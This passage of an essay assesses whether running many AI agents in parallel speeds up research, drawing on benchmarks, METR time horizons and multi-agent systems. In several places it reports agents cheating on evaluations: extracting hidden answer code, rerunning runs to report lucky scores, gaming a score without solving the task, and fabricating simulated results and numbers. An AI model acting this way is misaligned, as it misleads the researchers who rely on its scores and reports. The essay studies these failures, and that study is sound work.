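
### Writing the paper

Several people can write different parts of a paper at once, and they can start some parts before the experiments finish. While Wang's largest models were still training, one helper could have described the eight versions of attention, another could have summarised earlier work on gates, and a third could have prepared the charts.

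One paper's argument had to wait for the last runs, because only the largest models showed how much filtering mattered. An introduction written after the small runs would have made the wrong claim. The main claim also determines the title, the order of the results and the conclusion, so co-authors who write those parts separately have to agree on the claim first and rewrite their parts if it changes. Agreeing on a claim in advance can be harder than fixing a software interface before coding, because writers often discover what they want to argue while writing.

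Checking a draft is easy to do in parallel. One agent can check each citation while another compares each number with the program that produced it. These checks would catch the quotation errors that McGuire's experts found, but an exaggerated claim of consensus is harder to catch because the checker has to know the whole literature.

Writing is probably a small part of a project, though neither Owen nor Epoch AI measured its share. If it takes two weeks of a six-month project, writing the paper instantly would make the project only 1.08 times as fast. If AI cut the other 24 weeks to two, writing would take half the project's time, so speeding it up would matter more.

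### Which class each activity belongs to

Reading can mostly be divided up and done in parallel, and it becomes more like a search when the goal is to find one particular fact. Anthropic's timings directly support this, though only for a handful of agents doing web searches.

Several people can also run analyses in parallel, but it is hard to tell which analysis is right. More analysts help if the laboratory decides beforehand how to combine their results, or can test the chosen analysis on new data.

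Several people or agents can divide up a paper's sections and checks, but one of them has to keep the argument coherent, so the core of writing is sequential. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared how long one writer and several writers take.

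## Many short attempts compared with one long effort

A laboratory with 32 hours to spend on a problem could make one long attempt, or make 64 half-hour attempts and keep the best. The short attempts can all run at once and finish in half an hour, so research would be much faster if they worked as well as the long one. The experiment that started this comparison found that short attempts suited AI models better than people.

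### RE-Bench

*RE-Bench*, published in 2024 by Wijk and colleagues at METR, consists of seven small research problems, each with a numerical score that a program can calculate. One task is to make a training program run faster without changing its results, and another is to write a fast routine for graphics cards. A third is to restore as much accuracy as possible to a language model whose word table has been scrambled. The others are to train a small chatbot by reinforcement learning, build a language model from a restricted set of operations, get an older model to solve programming puzzles, and use small runs to predict the best settings for a large one.

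The raw scores have different units, such as seconds or prediction error, so Wijk and colleagues rescaled them to put the starting solution that every worker receives at 0 and a strong expert solution at 1. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, 82% of which scored above 0.

The agents, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, made many shorter runs, some only half an hour long. Wijk and colleagues combined these by best-of-k, so an agent with a two-hour budget could make four half-hour runs and count only the highest score. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts with two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents with 32 hours, so the experts overtook the agents somewhere in between.

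Each human attempt lasted eight hours, so a 32-hour human score is the best of four attempts rather than the result of one 32-hour effort. The agents' scores were also best-of-k, but with many short attempts. One expert working for all 32 hours might have done better than the best of four who each had to start from nothing.

Selection by score helps agents because their results vary so much. Suppose one half-hour run in ten finds a trick worth 0.8 and the other nine get nowhere. The average run scores 0.08, but somebody with a stopwatch can throw the failures away at almost no cost:

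| Budget | Half-hour runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 | 0.28 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 0.65 |
| 32 hours | 64 | 0.80 |
| 128 hours | 256 | 0.80 |

The score then stops rising because no run can complete work that takes more than half an hour of consecutive steps. People benefit more from extra time. An expert may spend most of the first two hours reading the code and waiting for a test to finish, with little to show for it, but knows much more when choosing what to try in the sixth hour. Wijk and colleagues observed that the agents had trouble reacting to surprises and building on their own earlier progress.

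### MLE-bench

A month before RE-Bench, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 Kaggle contests. An agent had 24 hours and one graphics card per contest, and earned a medal if its result would have won one on the human leaderboard. In contests with at least 1,000 teams, a medal required finishing in the top 10%.

The best agent, based on o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of contests with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. If every contest had been equally hard, eight independent attempts would have won medals in 77% of them. The agent repeatedly won medals in many of the same contests, just as the Llama models solved the same maths problems.

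Making several attempts helped GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, more than spending longer on a single attempt. It won medals in 8.7% of contests with one 24-hour attempt, 11.8% with one 100-hour attempt, and 17.0% with six separate 24-hour attempts. The six attempts used more machine time than the 100-hour attempt (144 hours in total), but they could all have finished within a day if run in parallel.

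These figures overstate the benefit of separate attempts, because Chan and colleagues counted a contest as won if any of the attempts earned a medal. A real contestant has to choose which attempt to submit without seeing the final scores. During the 100-hour runs, GPT-4o's medal count sometimes fell because its scaffold, the program that manages a model's tools and attempts, picked the wrong version as its best. An agent that had to choose among its own eight attempts would probably earn medals in fewer than 34.1% of contests.

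The scaffold also determined how much of the available time the model used. AIDE, which Chan and colleagues used for the results above, repeatedly prompts the model to improve its solution. Two general-purpose scaffolds let the model stop at any time, and it sometimes stopped within minutes. GPT-4o won medals in only 0.8% of contests with one of them and 4.4% with the other. Adding a second graphics card made no clear difference, and Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use it in the logs they read.

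Models may also have read the winning solutions, which are public. To test this, Chan and colleagues rewrote the contest descriptions to make them hard to recognise, and GPT-4o's score fell from 8.5% to 8.4%. They point out that this result may not hold for later models. *MLE-bench* scores have risen since then. *The FM Agent* (2025) reported more medals than any earlier system it was compared with.

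The Kaggle results of Hambardzumyan and colleagues give a cleaner comparison because they include equal totals of agent time. Eight separate agents did about as well in three hours as one agent did in 24. On these scored problems, a laboratory could replace one 24-hour attempt with eight separate three-hour attempts and score almost as well, at least until the separate attempts stop improving.

### What a time horizon measures

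The agents in both 2024 studies are now several generations old. METR later combined the RE-Bench tasks with others in a larger suite that it uses to track newer models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from that length. The time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

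In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months.

A horizon of 27 hours means that the tasks take people about 27 hours, though the agent may finish them much sooner. METR also intends each task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task. The rising horizon is therefore evidence that an agent can now get through much longer chains of dependent steps in a single attempt than in 2024, which weakens the case for many short runs. The time budget at which people overtake agents, which RE-Bench measured, has probably grown a lot.

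The exact number is uncertain, partly because the human timings are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too. Most human times for the new suite are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

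Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take humans aren't equally hard for AI models either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than the one from thirty minutes to five hours.

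A more serious problem for best-of-k is that an agent can raise its score by cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. R&D World reports three estimates of the model's time horizon: 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

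Picking the best of k runs makes cheating a bigger problem, because a run that cheats tends to have the highest score. If one run in twenty cheats its way to a top score, the best of 64 runs will be a cheat 96% of the time. Somebody then has to read the winning solution, and probably several runners-up.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

METR's November report also included tasks where judgement matters more. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Models are improving at this task, though. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as borderline above the bar, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. In another task, models were worse than people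 at rating philosophical arguments. With only a few such tasks, it is hard to identify a trend.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at ordinary work inside AI companies. Faisal reports that the task length at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The estimates on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer, but Naam got them by converting another index of AI ability into METR's units, which adds uncertainty. OpenAI's own success rates from October suggest a smaller but still large gap, with a task length at a 50% success rate of probably around two hours, compared with METR's 27 hours.

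Newsroom America attributes part of the difference to reinforcement learning, which works well when a program can check the answer but is hard to apply when nobody can define success or confirming it takes months. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI abilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

Scored tasks therefore favour agents in two ways. A laboratory can run many attempts and pick the best, and each attempt is also better because the companies trained the models on similar tasks. Only the first advantage comes from working in parallel. Time horizons measure single attempts, so the gap between METR's scored and unscored tasks is little evidence of whether more agents would help.

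### 3,000 GPU-hours for a new training method

A clear score isn't always enough. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a way to improve a language model by further training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-card time, equivalent to one card running for about four months, and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either model to have seen it.

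Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training significantly slower. At similar wall-clock times, the part of Sol's method that was within the task's scope achieved 15% of the gain, and Sol seems to have copied that part from earlier techniques it knew about.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a method has no effect and its score varies randomly between runs, the best of ten runs will still look about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, and the best of fifty about 2.2. In RE-Bench's routine for graphics cards, by contrast, the fastest version is still fast when timed again. Owen and Bye had to check each claim themselves and excluded the gains from reruns.

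Owen and Bye then tested whether the models had fallen short only because they lacked the idea. Newer models, released during the study, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, while Fable 5.1 tried it and abandoned it after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original, even though contamination usually inflates a model's results. Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

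The study covers one method and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. SDPO is also a success that its developers chose to publish, and many of their colleagues' ideas presumably failed. A fair estimate of how many agents it takes to replace such a group would need to count those failures too.

### Six days on an unanswered question

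*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions that had no automatic score. The questions were the main ones from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for tables of data is facing data unlike what it was built for. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 of model credit and separate credit for graphics cards. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work.

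The two reviewers gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Poor engineering was not the reason, since the agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

The agents gave up on those hypotheses too quickly. For the paper on personas, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it tried one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. For the paper on tables, the agent tested six approaches on small artificial datasets, rejected them within fourteen hours and concluded that no such detector could exist. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline but never went back to the problem. Both runs used less than half of their model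 credit. Two years earlier, GPT-4o had also stopped early in *MLE-bench* when its scaffold allowed it to.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's scaffold, in case their own scaffold had caused the earlier failures. This agent made the opposite mistake and spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. It had little money left to test its chosen method properly, though nearly 100 hours remained. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways.

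None of the three runs was really a six-day effort, so the study shows that agents used a long budget badly, but not what they would do with six days of sustained work. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have led to longer papers with the same flaws, because the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data. They also didn't ask a person to work on either question for six days. The study therefore compares days of agent work with the months the original authors spent, whereas RE-Bench timed both agents and people.

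The researchers list other reasons for caution. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report failure, which may have encouraged the negative result on tables. The study could not use Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research, and newer models have come out since.

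### Choosing among unscored papers

A laboratory could run a hundred agents on each question because a single agent often fails to produce a good paper. If each agent independently had a one in fifty chance of success, the chance of getting at least one good paper would be 87%, but somebody would still have to identify it among the hundred attempts.

The agents in the Kirgis study could have AI reviewers check their drafts, and these reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether that reviewer would have accepted a good one. One external reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that opinion too much weight.

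Human reviewers are not very consistent either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same set of papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been rerun. The original authors were better judges because they knew the questions well, but each review took days. At two days per paper, one expert would need 200 working days to choose the best of a hundred, which is probably longer than many researchers spend writing a paper.

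Readers may also be unable to tell from a paper alone whether it is sound. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a set of open scientific problems for agents, warns that a paper can seem convincing even though nobody ran its experiments as described. It gives each agent a direction chosen by a scientist, because a weak paper from an agent that picked its own question could reflect either a poor idea or poor execution. Separating the choice of idea from its execution might also reduce the work a search requires. Experts could judge a hundred one-page plans in a day or two, have agents carry out the best few, and then check the agents' code and data.

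Some unscored problems contain parts that can be scored. An agent that studies personas can run many independent training runs and measure each one, even though no program can score whether the question was worth asking. Kirgis and colleagues' agents already did this part without much difficulty. Extra copies could have retested the six rejected approaches in parallel on larger datasets, so that none was dropped because of a single small test. This would have required a coordinator to notice that the first tests were too weak. The agents' own reviewers had pointed this out, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

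## Systems of AI agents that run whole research projects

Several groups have built AI systems that carry a project from the first idea to a finished paper. A laboratory can run many such projects at once as separate attempts. Within one project, the designers must decide which steps agents can do in parallel and which must wait for others.

### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed the AI Scientist with university researchers. The first version, from 2024, started from a program that people had written, planned up to five experiments and ran them one after another. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) replaced this fixed order with a search that runs several experiments at once. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions and tests of the papers that the two versions produced.

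The system proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it, in that order. The experiments have four stages: a working prototype, tuning of the settings, the main experiments and ablations. In each stage, the system starts from one program, writes several altered versions and runs them at the same time. It then picks some of these to repair or improve in the next round. At the end of the stage, a language model chooses the best program as the starting point for the next stage.

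| Phase | Side by side | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Separate runs on different topics | Each new idea, because the model sees its earlier ideas and must differ from them |
| Experiments | The programs in a round, and repeats with different seeds | The rounds, and the four stages |
| Writing | Little | Up to 20 rounds of literature search, then revisions |
| Review | Five reviews of the same paper | A final decision that needs all five |

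The search can try 21 programs in the first stage and 12 in each of the other three, and each program can run for up to an hour. Run one at a time, they could take up to 57 hours, whereas a paper usually takes from several hours to about 15. Many programs crash or finish early, so the difference doesn't measure the speed-up from running them in parallel. With more machines, a round could include more programs, but a program that needs three successive repairs would still take three rounds.

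Sakana tested the system at a workshop on negative results at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organisers' agreement. The researchers chose three of about 40 ideas the system proposed, ran the whole process several times for each, and submitted the best paper from each. Human reviewers gave one paper an average score of 6.33 out of 10, and the organisers would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

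The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three average submissions, judged independently, would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, so the result is weak evidence of quality. Yamada and colleagues were asking only whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would. When they checked the accepted paper's code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data.

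Outsiders were harsher about the first version. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that four of the system's seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper claimed to save energy because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had risen. Another five experiments failed to run, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which also cites a test by Luo and colleagues of whether audits can detect hidden faults in the methods of AI-written research. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while audits that included the files from the work were right 81.5% of the time.

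A laboratory that ran a thousand such projects would need to find the good papers among them. Sakana's automated reviewer agreed with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. On papers from 2025, however, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human committees in an earlier experiment. It also turned down 17% of the papers the conference had accepted. At those rates, if 100 of the thousand papers were good, the reviewer would accept 83 of them and 468 of the other 900.

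### Nine automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which the goal was to raise a score, with no paper to judge. The task came from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. A strong model had to be trained using only the answers of a much weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means that the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

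According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days on four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each ran experiments in its own sandbox, a separate computing environment. The copies posted findings on a shared forum, uploaded code to a common store and sent their results to a server that returned the score. After 800 agent-hours they had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

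The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent their own and submit as many answers as they liked. The technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), also reports no run with a single agent, so we can't tell how close to 0.97 one agent would have come in five days, or in 800 hours.

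Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle do months of human research in hours. Each fine-tuning run, a short round of extra training, took up to two hours. At least 60 runs fit one after another in five days, but only a few fit in six hours. Thousands of agents could therefore finish in hours only if the good methods didn't depend on a long series of earlier results.

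The methods carried over unevenly to other problems. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics data and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse on code. When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system for its products, the gain was half a point, within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, this was the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have had a production trial. Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because the method relies on the large model's own preferences between answers, and these gave too weak a signal. They had tried only one simple way of eliciting those preferences.

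Anthropic's August follow-up had more success. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours they tried over 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on tests of safe behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. These agents experimented on the large model, whereas the April method came from experiments on small models.

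### Why the problem suited parallel agents

Anthropic chose the April problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, and says that most alignment problems are much less neat. Each agent could use the score to tell at once whether an idea had worked, and the others could use it to decide which forum posts deserved attention. Without it, people would have had to make these judgments and choose a winner at the end by comparing papers. The models were also small enough for quick experiments.

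Anthropic concludes that a large volume of cheap experiments might make up for weak research taste, and that designing good tests could then become the bottleneck. Its own experiment supports the second claim. Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways the researchers had not foreseen, and Anthropic had to detect and disqualify those entries. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight. With a thousand agents searching, somebody would have to check many more high scores.

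### A shared record with no planner

NVIDIA's *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) set 13 agents to work for nearly 12 days on giving a new language model useful parameters without training it. The agents had no manager and did not talk to each other. They could draw on 141 existing models, none of which had the same dimensions as the new one. They recorded every result, failed attempt, hypothesis and check in Git, linked to the work it built on. An agent read a summary of this record, picked an earlier result, changed one thing, tested it and published the outcome.

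The agents made 1,703 contributions and reduced the prediction error from 3.39 bits per byte, the level of random parameters, to 1.899. An ordinary trained model of about the same size reaches roughly 1.0. The winning method builds, directly or indirectly, on 145 contributions by 15 accounts. In most cases where one of these built on another, the two came from different accounts, so the agents did use each other's work.

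Most of the progress, however, came while only five agents were working. The first 18 scored results accounted for about 98% of the total improvement, and they came within about 13 hours of the first attempt. The other eight agents started the next day. More than 1,100 further scored results reduced the error by another 0.03. Easy gains come first in most searches, so this doesn't show that the extra agents were useless, and Zhang and colleagues say that measuring their contribution fairly would need a matched comparison.

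### Small teams, large teams and managers

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of organizing 100 agents that each work for 12 hours. The 12 tasks have automatic scores and include writing formal proofs and fast routines for graphics cards. The agents worked alone, in ten separate teams of ten, or, on four of the tasks, in one team of 100. Members of a team shared a forum, and the researchers kept the best result from any agent or team.

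Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. Wang and colleagues also ran a single team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%.

Their explanation extends the best-of-k argument. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores on average

μ + σ × a(N),

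where a(N) is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On a task of classifying the points of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1. Working together raised the average by more than the smaller number of attempts cost. One team of 100 gets a single draw, with a(1) = 0, and can win only if its average is very high. On all four tasks, teams of 100 did worse than teams of 64.

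For nine of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams would win. It did badly where many agents failed outright or hit a maximum score. The evidence on large teams is thin, with one to five runs of each size. The forum also showed members of the largest teams only the newest and unread posts.

On the network task, doubling one agent's time from six hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing a forum for six hours scored 5.4 points more than one agent did in that time. Adding a second agent therefore improved the score more than doubling the time did, which is rare in the evidence on parallel work.

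Wang and colleagues also tried teams in which a manager agent assigned the work. On all three tasks they report, these teams did worse than teams without a manager and worse than separate agents, because workers waited for the manager and could share findings only through it. Kim and colleagues had found a large gain from a central orchestrator in financial analysis, but Wang's agents had less need for another agent to check their work because they could score it with a program.

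| System | Who chooses each agent's work | How agents share | How a result is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | The system, in fixed stages | Programs passed down the tree | A language model picks one program per stage |
| Anthropic's nine researchers | Each agent, from a suggested direction | Forum and code store | Automatic score |
| Agora | Each agent | Git record open to all | Automatic score, with some results rerun by other agents |
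| Wang's teams of ten | Each agent | Forum inside the team, nothing between teams | Automatic score of the best team |

### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, which form three groups. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), experts labelled the first set of records, which covered 150 tasks and five frameworks (software for building agent teams). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a larger set of 1,642 records from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model. The frameworks included general tools and one for writing software, so the last column of the table is an inference about research.

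| Group | Examples | Where it would appear in a research project |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task or the assigned role, repeating steps, losing track of earlier work | Planning and running experiments: an agent tests something other than what the plan required, or reruns a test that already failed |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking when instructions are unclear, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input | Handing over code and results: an agent tunes a program without learning that a colleague has found a fault in its data |
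| Checking | Stopping too early, checking wrongly or not at all | Analysis and writing: a team writes up a result that nobody has reproduced |

Some of the failures already described fit these groups. For example, one of Kirgis and colleagues' agents stopped exploring far too early, and the AI Scientist's invented numbers got into its papers because no step compared them with the logs.

Incorrect verification may matter most. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to its own agents, which investigated the causes of problems, and found that incorrect verification separated failed from successful runs better than anything else on the list. With one model, Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

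Cemri and colleagues found that clearer roles and better orchestration weren't enough to remove the failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their argument that better models alone won't be enough either, since a badly organised group of capable people can also fail. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and Wang's teams did well with no roles at all, so the failure frequencies from that year are probably out of date. The failure categories may last longer because they describe the places where work passes from one agent to another.

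### Choosing the problem

In all these systems, people chose the problem. Sakana's researchers took the theme from the workshop and picked three ideas out of 40. Anthropic and NVIDIA wrote the task and the scoring program before any agent started. A team can't begin until someone has chosen a problem, and a poor choice wastes the whole team's time.

Wen and colleagues tried deciding more at the start by having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but progress was much worse. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and agents committed to one kept using compute on it after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have switched to something else. Vague directions worked better because each agent could still change its plan. Agents also did worse when they had to plan, code, test and analyse in a set order than when they had no fixed workflow. These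 findings come from development runs that the team did not repeat at full scale.

### Copies that converge

Nine copies of one model may pursue fewer than nine lines of research. When Anthropic started its agents without separate directions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas, mostly variants of self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They still reached almost three times the human score, but made much less progress than agents that each had a different starting point, even a vague one.

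In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent several days improving a language model by further training. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main source, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in their first mixtures. None ran a controlled comparison with another source. Together, they looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets. By the fourth day, all four were refining the same model.

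Sharing results can narrow the search further. In Agora, more than a third of all activity after five days concerned one family of similar contributions. The researchers then added summaries of neglected work and told eight of the agents to avoid the crowded family. Within about three hours, an agent had improved the best score by working on a part of the model that others had mostly left alone. Because the researchers made both changes at once, their effects can't be separated, and all the improvement after that point made up less than half a percent of the total. The size of the crowded family also depends on how similar contributions must be to be grouped together. At the stricter default setting, the largest family would have held about 8% of the activity.

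Another remedy is to give the agents different starting points. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) found that parallel copies began with nearly identical searches. Generating a large set of first searches and giving the copies the most varied ones raised success by five to seven percentage points on questions that need several searches, with the same compute. Wang's teams preserve variety by working separately, so a team that settles on a poor idea can't pass it on to the other nine.

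Convergence isn't always a mistake. In Anthropic's August study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, used one published technique, and the agents still closed much of the gap. If that technique was the best available, trying others would have slowed the work, but a laboratory can learn whether it was the best only by testing others.

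### Merging

Keeping only the best result is easy but discards the other agents' improvements. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), agents exchange conclusions after each cycle, and a final step keeps the best program that any of them wrote. If one agent finds a better learning rate and another finds a better attention layer, the final program includes only one of these improvements unless an agent has combined them.

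*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining agents on an autoresearch task. In the first, three agents each changed a copy of a training program. When more than one change helped, a coordinator combined the helpful changes into a fourth program and trained that too. The system kept the combined version only if it beat the best single change, so merging could never make the result worse. But the combined program can't be trained until the separate runs finish, so even with a processor for each agent, a round could take up to twice as long as it would without merging.

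In the second arrangement, three specialists took turns editing one program, making six edits in total before any training. The program crashed more often because later edits conflicted with earlier ones, and a separate agent had to repair it. Shen and colleagues judged the first arrangement better for making many small improvements in a limited time, and the second better for making deep changes to a model's design with more time. The agents in both arrangements ran on fairly weak models, and the specialists' advantage on deep changes may not hold for models that can make such changes alone.

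### Agreeing what a result means

Agents can misinterpret their results even when their work is scored, and when it isn't, they may report experiments they never ran. *MLR-Bench* (2025), a test of agents on open-ended machine learning research, traced invalid results to a coding agent that could not get its experiment to run and generated simulated results instead. Every later step, from the analysis to the write-up, then depended on made-up data, so adding more agents to those steps would have produced the paper faster without making its results valid.

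Discussion among agents doesn't reliably correct mistakes. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents estimated probabilities for a set of markets. In one case, they criticised each other's estimates until the group abandoned a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in a chain, and later agents answered confidently without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

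Agora's remedy was to have agents rerun one another's results. They posted 165 checks of 95 results and reported no failures. One check differed from the original by slightly more than the brief allowed, but the agent blamed the hardware and confirmed the result anyway. Repeating the same code on the same kind of processor gives exactly the same score, so these checks could have exposed missing files or false numbers but couldn't show why a method worked. When the error stopped falling at about 1.90, the agents published explanations, but nobody tested these independently.

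## Team size and discovery in human science

Human scientists also work alone, in small groups and in very large teams, and databases of papers and patents include all three. These databases cover tens of millions of projects, far more than any experiment with AI agents, but they can't prove that a team's size caused its results, because nobody assigns scientists to teams at random. Much of the research that uses these databases relies on one measure, the disruption index.

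### The disruption index

When a paper changes a field, later authors may stop citing the work it replaced. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith built an index on this idea in 2017:

D = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. Scores run from −1 to 1. A high score means the paper displaced its sources, and a negative score means it developed them.

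Suppose six later papers cite a paper but none of its sources, two cite it together with one of its sources, and two cite only its sources. The paper's score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) gives Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA a score of 0.96, in the top 1%, and the 2001 paper on the human genome a score of −0.017, in the bottom 6%.

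### Wu, Wang and Evans on small and large teams

Wu, Wang and Evans calculated the disruption index for journal papers, US patents and GitHub software projects in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017; final version in *Nature*, 2019). The journal papers were from 1954 to 2014, a period for which their database held 42 million papers. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the 5% most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive.

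Large teams also tended to build on recent, popular work, and small teams on older, less popular work. This finding is based only on the age and citation counts of the references, so it doesn't depend on the disruption index.

Small and large teams may contain different people or do different kinds of science. To check this, Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers that the same scientists wrote in teams of different sizes, and controlled for the content of each paper's title and abstract. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained. But a scientist might still save riskier projects for working alone, and the measured effect of team size would include the effect of that choice.

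The pattern held in 90% of disciplines. Engineering and computing were the consistent exceptions, perhaps because researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences and the database contained only journals. Machine learning is part of computing, so the study is weak evidence about AI research.

### The dispute over reference lists

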